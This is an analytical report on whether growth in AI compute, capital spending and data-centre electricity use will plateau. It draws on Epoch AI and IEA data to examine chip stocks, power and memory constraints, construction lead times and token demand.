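# Will growth in AI compute and energy use level off, and how should the range of forecasts be bounded?

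## What is growing, and what would count as a plateau?

AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors and similar chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Developers use these chips to train a model, by adjusting its internal numbers using huge amounts of data, and then to run it for users, which is called inference. Both jobs use computing power, or compute. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the world's supply of AI compute, the spending on it and the electricity it uses have all grown exponentially. Forecasters disagree about how long that can last.

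Forecasters disagree partly because "AI compute growth" can refer to at least six quantities, which grow at very different rates. One increases about fivefold a year, while another, the electricity use of all data centres, rose 17% in 2025. A claim that growth will level off means little unless the forecaster says which quantity they mean.

### Six quantities and their growth

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers, or FLOP, used to train a single model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, finds that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The trend is based mostly on older models, and Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't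 use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed models are thin after early 2025.

The compute stock is the combined computing capacity of all existing AI chips. Chips vary widely in performance, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real workloads can run well below these peak rates. The chip counts are also estimates, based on company accounts, analysts and press reports, with 90% intervals that mostly span a factor of two.

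By this measure, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take two. In a later *Data Insights* entry, from November 2026, Epoch AI reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

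Compute additions are the new capacity sold or installed in a quarter or a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 they grew roughly sixfold, as buyers rushed to get the H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between product generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

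The 2023 surge also explains why growth in the stock has lately seemed to slow. When additions grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, but after a surge it takes a few years to slow to that rate. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, compared with about threefold for 2025 and 2.6-fold in the latest figure. This is roughly what one would expect if additions grew steadily at 2.5-fold a year, with no new constraint on the industry.

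Capital spending covers chips, buildings and power equipment, but not running costs. Most of it comes from hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts capital spending by five technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise another 75% in 2026. Epoch AI describes hyperscaler spending as growing at a fairly steady 70% a year. The average is lower over a longer period. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or grown between 50% and 60% a year.

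These sums differ from what AI developers pay for compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so they record compute as a running cost, while the cloud companies that own the hardware record the capital spending. The developers' compute bills are rising faster than the industry's investment, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

Power capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the maximum electrical load that a set of chips and the buildings that house them can draw at one moment. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplies each chip's maximum rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other overheads. This is an upper bound because it assumes that every chip is installed and running at full power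 at the same time. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that the capacity of data centres built specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, which is slightly more than doubling each year.

Electricity use, measured in terawatt-hours, is what the facilities actually consume over a year. The IEA found that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and that consumption in AI-focused data centres rose 50%. The 17% figure covers everything that runs in a data centre, including email, video and banking, so it is a poor measure of growth in AI alone. Converting gigawatts to terawatt-hours can also overstate consumption. A 30 GW load running without pause for a year would consume about 263 TWh, more than half of what all data centres used in 2025, and AI chips must have used less than that.

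Some of the most quoted numbers describe single companies or sites, so they belong to none of the six. Epoch AI finds that the largest computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Record sites and leading developers can grow faster than the world total only while their share of it rises, which cannot continue indefinitely. A slowdown in such a series may therefore mean only that the share has stopped rising.

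### Two identities

Two pieces of arithmetic connect these quantities. They hold by definition, so all the argument is about what goes into them.

The first is that additions equal spending multiplied by compute per dollar, so the growth factor for additions is the product of the other two growth factors. Epoch AI uses an improvement of about 30% a year in the compute a dollar of chips buys. With spending up 70%, additions should grow by 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2-fold. The measured figure is 2.5-fold, which is a tolerable fit for two series with wide errors. An obvious reason for the gap is that hyperscaler capital spending is a rough stand-in for spending on AI chips. It includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, and it leaves out every other buyer.

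The identity strictly holds only if spending and performance per dollar count the same dollars. Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars, so popular chips count more than rare ones. The matching spending figure is inflation-adjusted spending on chips alone. Total capital spending can rise while additions of computing capacity stay flat if buildings and power equipment take a growing share of each budget.

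In the second identity, electricity equals compute in use multiplied by the energy intensity of compute, which is the electricity used per unit of computation, including cooling and other overheads. The identity counts only compute in use because a chip in a warehouse is part of the stock but draws no electricity.

OpenAI is the clearest example because it has disclosed its year-end power capacity for three consecutive years: 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power roughly tripled each year, but compute roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt. Compute per gigawatt rose by about a third a year.

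The same arithmetic reveals an inconsistency in the global data. If the world's AI compute tripled in 2025 and each unit needed a quarter less power, electricity use for AI should have risen about 2.2-fold. The IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres is 1.5-fold. Delays in installing chips do not explain the difference, because the stock had been growing at least as fast the year before. Many AI chips may sit in mixed facilities that the IEA does not class as AI-focused, chips may run further below their rated power as fleets grow, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Public data do not show which. A forecast of electricity use built up from chip counts will therefore tend to be higher than one that extends the electricity statistics, and a forecaster who switches between them halfway will produce a bend in the curve caused only by the change of method.

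### What happens when spending goes flat

Suppose the amount of compute added each year has grown 2.5-fold annually for as long as the industry has existed, and then spending stops growing. Chips keep improving, so the same money buys 30% more compute each year.

If annual additions to the stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year and the latest year's were A, everything ever sold would total A + A/2.5 + A/6.25 and so on, or 1.67A. The latest year would therefore account for 60% of the stock, or 60 units in a stock of 100. If spending then stays flat but buys 30% more each year, the next three years add 78, 101 and 132 units, taking the stock to 178, 279 and 411. Its annual growth slows from 1.8-fold to 1.6-fold to 1.5-fold, but the stock still quadruples over three years in which spending did not rise. Epoch AI also says that flat spending on compute can go on enlarging the stock for years.

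The calculations so far have left out chip retirement. In the fifth column of the table below, each chip is retired after four years. The last column shows how much power the chips still in service draw, assuming compute per watt improves by 30% a year, close to the rate that OpenAI's disclosures imply.

| Year | Spending | Additions | Stock, no retirements | Stock, four-year chip life | Power draw, four-year chip life |
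|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 78 | 178 | 172 | 145 |
| 2 | 100 | 101 | 279 | 263 | 182 |
| 3 | 100 | 132 | 411 | 371 | 207 |
| 4 | 100 | 171 | 583 | 483 | 207 |

Retirement hardly matters at first. Under rapid growth, old chips are a small share of the total. Epoch AI does not subtract retirements from its counts because the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. An older Epoch AI analysis of Nvidia hardware found that a chip generation and its predecessors drop below half of cumulative compute about four years after launch, because so much newer capacity has been added. Retirement matters more when spending is flat. By year 4, the large batch from year 0 is leaving service, and the stock is 17% smaller than it would have been if no chips were retired. From then on, the stock grows at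 30% a year, the same rate at which compute per dollar improves.

Electricity use does level off when spending is flat. A dollar buys 30% more compute each year, but each unit of compute needs correspondingly less power, so a fixed budget buys the same number of watts every year. Power draw keeps rising until the whole fleet dates from the years of flat spending, after which new chips add only as much power draw as retired chips remove. In this example, that happens in year 3, at about twice the starting level. With chips that last six years, it would happen in year 5, at nearly three times the starting level. If spending levels off today, electricity use therefore plateaus only after most of a chip's lifetime, and the stock of compute does not plateau while chips keep getting better.

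The example leaves out at least one important factor, the effect of spending on the 30%. If demand were flat, chip sellers might cut prices, which would raise compute per dollar, but lower revenue could also slow the design of the next generation of chips.

### Four plateaus

A plateau in spending is the mildest of the four plateaus. In the table, everything else is still growing a year after spending levels off.

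With compute per dollar improving 30% a year, annual additions of compute level off only if spending falls by about 23% a year. If additions did stay at 60 units a year and chips lasted four years, the stock of compute would rise from 97 units to 154, 204 and then 240, where it would stay. Electricity use would peak in year 2 at about 50% above its starting level, then fall below that level by year 5 as more efficient chips replaced older ones.

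The stock stops growing only when additions no longer exceed retirements, and at the end of a long boom very few chips are due to retire. In the example, only about 4 units reach the end of their life in the first year, compared with 60 units added in the year just past, so stopping the stock's growth immediately would require sales to fall by about 94%. A plateau in the stock within a year or two is therefore hard to reach without a near-total stop in chip production. If additions stay level for a whole chip lifetime, the stock plateaus without any collapse in sales.

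Electricity use levels off when energy per computation falls as fast as compute in use rises. At the present growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, energy per computation would have to fall by 60% every year, but in OpenAI's fleet it has fallen by only about a quarter a year. If compute grew by 30% a year, the required fall would be about 23%, so OpenAI's rate would be more than enough. Efficiency could therefore flatten electricity use while compute keeps growing, but only if compute growth had already slowed a great deal for some other reason.

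Training compute can grow at a different rate from the total stock, because it depends on how much of the stock a few developers can obtain and how they divide it between training and inference. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI works through a case in which the two start from 20% and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, after which they can grow no faster than the industry does. Growth in training compute could then drop sharply even if additions to the stock and spending did not change, so such a drop would not be evidence of a general plateau.

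A plateau should mean no growth for at least a year, because chip sales come in generations and it is normal for them to stay level for a quarter or two before a new product. Slower growth is not a plateau. In the largest slowdown in the additions series, growth fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold, and additions still more than doubled every year after that.

Measuring compute in H100-equivalents can also understate growth. The unit measures peak operations, but users are getting more work out of each operation as chips and software adapt to the models that run on them. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The amount of work AI does could therefore keep growing even if compute levels off.

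Forecasters who expect growth to level off usually give one of three causes, each of which first affects a different term in the identities. Efficiency gains in hardware lower energy intensity, so they affect electricity use first. Efficiency gains in algorithms lower the compute a given task requires, so they reduce compute in use first, at least until people find more tasks. Regulation mostly affects power capacity first, through permits, grid connections and local consent. The IEA reports that applications for data centres are already straining planning systems and that communities are pushing back. A legal cap on the size of training runs, however, would affect training compute first. Economic shocks usually affect spending first, and spending is more exposed to them now that data-centre investment exceeds what companies can fund from their own balance sheets. Supply shocks are an exception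 because they limit additions directly. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs, limits how many chips manufacturers can ship, however much customers are willing to spend. The IEA expects the shortage to last through at least the end of 2027.

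## Can chips, power and construction keep pace?

The industry cannot get more memory at short notice, and chip plants, power stations and grid connections take years to build, so growth in compute could slow even if buyers had unlimited money. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that these physical limits would allow a training run of up to about 2×10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The trend at the time led to about the same figure, since the largest runs then used about 5×10²⁵ FLOP and six years of fourfold annual growth would multiply that by 4,096.

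### Four ceilings, as calculated in 2024

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4×10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times the power of the Llama cluster, or 6 GW.

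It then estimated how much power one developer could get. US data-centre capacity would rise from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, and uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW. If the largest company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into a single run, the run would have about 8 GW, spread over many sites. Allowing for error at each step widened the estimate to a range of 2 to 45 GW.

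The limit on chips depended on how fast manufacturers could expand production. Epoch AI projected that AI chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with the growth of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor into one unit. A training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, which a developer with a fifth of the world's supply would have once the total reached about 100 million.

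The data ceiling on training compute follows from a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, under which a model should train on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter (a number that training adjusts). Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6 × D × D/20 operations, or 0.3D². The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, enough for a run of about 8×10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video raise the limit, though nobody knows how much text a second of video is equivalent to.

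Latency, the delay while signals travel between chips, limits how many operations fit into a training run of a given length. A model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch must pass forwards and backwards through every layer. Epoch AI put the minimum delay at about 110 microseconds per layer within one server and around 400 across many servers. Adding chips does not shorten this delay, and very large batches bring little benefit.

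| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power, many sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | Runs of up to nine months | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power looked likely to bind first and chips second. Whether anyone would pay for such a run was outside the calculation.

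### How the forecasts have fared

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, reached a similar conclusion. It extrapolated to training runs of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, half the earlier figure, but put their power demand at about 10 GW instead of 6 GW. Most of the difference comes from the 2024 calculation's assumption that runs would become three times longer. Without that assumption, the 2024 method gives 17 GW for 2×10²⁹ FLOP and 8.5 GW for 10²⁹ FLOP.

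The later report also treated data as a less serious constraint. Developers might use up public human-written text before 2027, but models can now generate much of their own training material. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of generated tokens when it trained its R1 reasoning model.

Training compute is hard to check against the forecasts because the largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, from mid-2025. Grok 4 used 5×10²⁶ FLOP, more than the roughly 2×10²⁶ that the 2024 trend implied by then. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4, it would reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029.

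The largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If it ran at 30% of peak speed for two months, it could complete a training run of about 5×10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the trend continues, training runs will reach about 4×10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, so a developer with the whole site to itself could still keep up.

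Supply has grown faster than the middle of the 2024 projections. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, most of them in the United States, already have 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment, about half of what the study expected AI to have across the United States by 2030. The amount of compute added each year has grown 2.5-fold annually. If each year's new chips are 44% faster than the previous year's, as the study assumed, this implies that the number of chips added has grown about 74% a year, in the upper half of the projected range. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million H100-equivalents during 2027.

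The 2024 estimates relied heavily on what utilities and chipmakers were planning at the time, and these suppliers raised their plans when orders arrived. A ceiling based on published plans is therefore likely to be too low several years out. It is more reliable for the next year or two, because few projects started now will be finished by then.

### Memory, packaging and fabs

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. The South Korean company SK Hynix, Nvidia's main HBM supplier, has repeatedly pushed back its forecast of when the shortage will end. In October 2025 it expected HBM to stay tight "even in 2027", according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). By July 2026 its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, was predicting that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage,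 Roach (2026) reported in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*. In October the company said demand would exceed supply through 2030 because leading-edge processes are difficult and new plants take a long time to build, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

The IEA is less specific about when the shortage will end, expecting it to last at least until the end of 2027. In *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, sees little chance that SK Hynix's planned plants will ease the shortage before late 2027.

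SK Hynix benefits when customers believe in a long shortage. It made an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026 and has signed long-term agreements, typically for five years, with 14 large customers. But investors worried that record spending on data centres would end in oversupply, according to Wang (2026) in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*. SK Hynix's shares lost about half their value between the middle of the year and late October, wrote Ganglani (2026) in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. These forecasts disagree more about demand than about factories. The same plants could leave buyers short in 2028 if AI spending keeps rising, or SK Hynix with unsold chips if it does not.

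Shipments can still rise quickly during a shortage, which means only that buyers want more than manufacturers can ship. The IEA dates the HBM shortage from about late 2025, and additions of compute have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. SK Hynix is bringing its new M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026 and expects the first phase of another new plant, at Yongin, to be fully operating in 2027. Ganglani reports that SK Hynix will spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025.

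One source of growth will run out, though. Memory makers have raised HBM output partly by shifting capacity from ordinary memory, which is why makers of phones and computers now face shortages and higher prices. Once memory makers have shifted as much capacity as they are willing to, HBM output can grow only as fast as they build and improve plants.

Even then, growth could slow sharply without stopping. At the low end of Epoch AI's 2024 range, manufacturers make 30% more chips each year. If each year's chips are also 44% faster than the previous year's, the amount of compute added still grows 1.9-fold a year. That may be somewhat optimistic if memory is scarce, because a faster chip usually needs more memory.

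Advanced packaging was the other main bottleneck in 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, had packaging capacity of about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023. That was projected to reach 33,000 to 35,000 by December 2024, and TSMC planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. Chip sales since then could not have grown as they did without a large expansion in packaging.

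Wafers, the silicon discs on which fabrication plants (fabs) print processors, may become the more lasting limit. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that two million H100s would use about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant process, so AI could grow by taking wafers from other products. One large buyer can absorb most of a process, as Apple did the year before when it took around 90% of TSMC's most advanced production. But Epoch AI expected leading-edge wafer output to grow only 5% to 20% a year. If the number of AI chips grows 74% a year and wafer output grows 20%, AI's share of wafers would grow 1.45-fold a year, from 5% to half in about six years, or around 2030. AI would reach that share sooner if newer chips each use more silicon. After that, AI chip production could grow little faster than fab capacity, and a new fab takes four to five years to build.

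### Power stations and grid connections

The cost of electricity is a minor obstacle. In 2024, H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of power they drew, while Epoch AI estimated that a gas power station cost $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, with the higher figure including carbon capture. Even if developers had to pay for all the power stations they needed, their hardware costs would have risen by only about 20%. That figure may reach 40% by 2030 as chips become cheaper relative to the power they draw.

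Time is a bigger problem. In the United States, a transmission line takes about ten years to complete. New power stations wait an average of five years for a grid connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. The country added an average of 25 GW of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010.

Since then, gas turbines have become scarce too, with orders rising 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Because grid connections are slow, developers are planning gas generators on their own sites, but only about a fifth of the US projects that the IEA tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building. The IEA calculates that developers must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site demands, because an isolated site needs its own reserve in case a generator fails and has to cope with computing loads that can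 swing by more than half within a second.

The IEA expects onsite gas to supply around 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. If that range refers to generating capacity, onsite gas can serve only 9 to 21 GW of load, because some capacity must be held in reserve. The IEA also doubts that onsite gas is a faster way to power data centres at scale while turbines are in short supply.

These numbers are small compared with the growth in compute. All the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW at full power. If the stock of compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and compute per watt rises 30% a year, power demand will grow 1.9-fold annually. It would pass 110 GW at the end of 2027 and 210 GW a year later, and reach nearly 800 GW at the end of 2030. Total US generating capacity is about 1,200 GW. Even if the starting figure is twice too high, demand in 2030 would be close to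 400 GW. Epoch AI thought that expanding beyond about 100 GW in the United States would take unprecedented effort. The load projected here would be spread around the world, but it would have to grow about sevenfold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030.

The compute stock is therefore very unlikely to keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030 unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far. Such a slowdown would still be far from a plateau. In the IEA's central projection, which accounts for supply bottlenecks, electricity use by AI-focused data centres triples between 2025 and 2030, or grows 25% a year. If compute per watt improves 30% a year, compute could grow about 1.6-fold a year, or 11-fold over the five years.

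### The largest sites

The size of the largest data centres shows how much power and hardware companies can bring together in one place. Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, which counts the computing equipment but not the cooling. In late November 2026 the five largest were:

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
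| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. Epoch AI says one in five of its estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the exact order means little. The gap between countries is much wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

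The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued from Colossus 2's present size, the largest site would reach about 4.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 GW by then. Based on known projects, growth in the record therefore slows from 2.3-fold a year to about 1.5-fold. Some other site could still be larger, but it would have to start soon. Growth in computing capacity will slow less because newer chips do more per watt. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected a return to trend as sites with more than 3 million H100-equivalents open.

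A pause in the record for the largest site does not limit the world's total, because companies can build more sites of the same size. It does matter for training runs, which are easiest to do in one place. Google has already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI calculated that an 11,000 km fibre loop linking sites across the United States would add only about a tenth of a second to each model update. With enough cable between the sites, this delay would not prevent a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP. But developers rarely link whole campuses at present, and they have not yet done so for a run at today's largest scale.

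### Do longer lead times slow growth?

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that construction times would slow growth even if no single resource ran out. Nobody knows how much money larger models will earn, so investors expand in stages and check the results of each before paying for the next. Each stage takes longer than the last because larger amounts of compute require slower kinds of construction.

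| What the developer must do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

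From this table Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. That is a fair reading, since lead times rise by four to five years over the four tenfold steps from $30 million to $300 billion. They apply the estimate to OpenAI, which at the time had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, they put the date at about 2035.

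The five-year delay is longer than one might first expect. Growing from $15 billion to a trillion dollars is a 67-fold increase, which at 2.2-fold a year takes 5.3 years and ends around the end of 2030. Each tenfold increase adds a year to the time a project takes, so a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, adds 1.8 years. If the only effect were to make the last project 1.8 years late, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars in late 2032.

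The date slips to 2035 only if the delays accumulate. Edelman and Ho describe this only in words, but a simple calculation reproduces their date. Suppose each 2.2-fold step takes the usual year plus however much lead times have lengthened by that point. Lead times lengthen by one year per tenfold increase, and a 2.2-fold increase is 0.34 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so each step adds 0.34 years to lead times. Using the average delay over each step, the first step takes 1.2 years, the second 1.5, the third 1.9, the fourth 2.2 and the fifth 2.5. The last third of a step takes another 0.9. The total is 10.2 years, 4.9 years longer than the trend, which puts the date in late 2035.

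Edelman and Ho are also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Near the end of the post they say that each tenfold might add "4 months instead of 8 months", although their main estimate is a year. The choice makes a large difference to when OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars:

| Added lead time per tenfold | Delay counted once | Delays accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Late 2032 | Late 2035 |
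| 8 months | Early 2032 | Early 2034 |
| 4 months | Mid-2031 | Mid-2032 |

The two columns reflect different investor behaviour. Delays accumulate when investors wait for each stage to open and earn money before they commit to the next. If they order the next stage before the last is finished, longer lead times still delay each project, but the delays do not add up. The industry has mostly been ordering ahead. Customers have already contracted for more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and several companies are building sites for 2028 before anyone knows what the 2026 sites will earn. This makes the dates in the middle column more likely for as long as companies can finance it.

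Lead times can also shrink. xAI built the first Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have raised the money, build a campus in phases, and perhaps one day automate much of the construction. Investors might learn to predict returns from test results instead of waiting for sales. Edelman and Ho accept these possibilities but do not expect them to prevent a slowdown.

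The record since then supports the critics on data centres. Colossus 2 went from no computing capacity in February 2025 to more than 1.2 GW of IT power 21 months later. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site to take until late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects completion in 2028. OpenAI's spending on compute has recently tripled each year, whereas the accumulating model implies that it would roughly double in the first year. One year is a weak test, since the model puts most of the delay after 2028. The argument for delays is stronger for fabs. None of the fast projects was a fab, and a company that wants a new leading-edge fab in 2031 has to start planning it now.

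### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

Developers can also increase training compute without new hardware by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the largest language-model training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

The length of training runs has a natural limit because a long run commits the developer to the methods and chips available when it started. A competitor who starts later can use better ones and may finish first with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the compute a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, so each year of waiting makes a dollar of training 4.05 times as effective. For a model due on a fixed date, the value of a run lasting L years is proportional to L divided by 4.05 to the power L.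 This is highest when L is 1/ln(4.05), or 0.715 years (8.6 months). On the trend since 2020, the largest runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. *AI in 2030* cites reports that the largest runs have settled at around two months. Extending a run from two months to 8.6 would increase its compute 4.3-fold, but by the formula it would be only twice as valuable, because the rest of the gain is lost to working with older methods. If chips ran short, developers could therefore lengthen runs once, which would provide about a year's growth in training compute.

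If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else makes up the difference, growth in training compute will fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold. Developers can make up the difference by using more chips per run, but each run would then take a share of the world's AI compute that grows faster and reaches its limit sooner. In 2025 the largest run used about 2.5% of that compute while it was under way, and the 2024 study's guess is that a single run might take at most about 26%. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year and runs get 1.4 times longer each year, fivefold annual growth in training compute would bring the largest run to that limit around 2032. If runs stay the same length, it would reach the limit in early 2029, and training compute could then grow only as fast as the stock.

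## Can revenue and finance pay for continued growth?

Goldman Sachs estimates that the world will invest about $1.02 trillion in AI in 2026, according to *8000亿资本开支不是顶？* (卜, 2026). Its economists started with the $794 billion of capital spending that analysts expected from hyperscalers. They added spending by private companies and companies outside the United States, then subtracted the more than $150 billion a year that hyperscalers were spending before the boom. Investment can keep growing only while customers pay enough for AI or investors believe they will.

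### Demand for tokens

Demand for tokens seems to be growing faster than the capacity to meet it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold.

To estimate supply, Epoch AI calculated how fast all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. Those chips provide roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. To answer a request, a chip must do arithmetic and move data in and out of memory, and the slower of the two determines its speed. Epoch AI worked out both speeds from the chips' specifications, then adjusted the results to fit 111 benchmark runs. In the best fit, chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

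The number of output tokens the chips could produce depends heavily on the length of the request. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long coding session, they could produce only 500 million. The arithmetic speed of the world's chips grows 3.4-fold a year and their memory speed 4.1-fold. Epoch AI uses the lower figure for growth in supply.

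The demand estimate is cruder. The number of tokens processed has grown about tenfold a year, both in Google's count of its own and in an estimate for all providers by Exponential View, a research firm. Neither figure accounts for model size, so much of the growth could come from small models that need little compute. Price cuts may also have encouraged some of it.

In absolute terms, demand was still well below supply. Exponential View's total works out at about 5 billion tokens a second, including input. If eight of every nine tokens are input, users were getting about 560 million output tokens a second, less than 3% of what the chips could produce for short requests. At the estimated growth rates, demand would catch up in a little over three years. This comparison leaves out the other 60% of the world's compute, but it also does not subtract the large share that developers use for training.

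A shortage is closer for long requests. Epoch AI calculated that the world's software engineers would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if all those who use AI daily used it as intensively as staff at Meta or Apple. The supply for the longest requests is 500 million a second. But the upper estimate of demand assumes that engineers use the full $300 a day that Apple reportedly allows some of its staff, and few employers are as rich as Apple.

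Prices are more direct evidence of scarcity. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly cost of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year, even though manufacturers were shipping far more compute. But demand is probably not the only cause. *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%* (Prior, 2026) reports that Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chipmaker Cerebras, says memory prices caused the recent increases.

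### What AI earns

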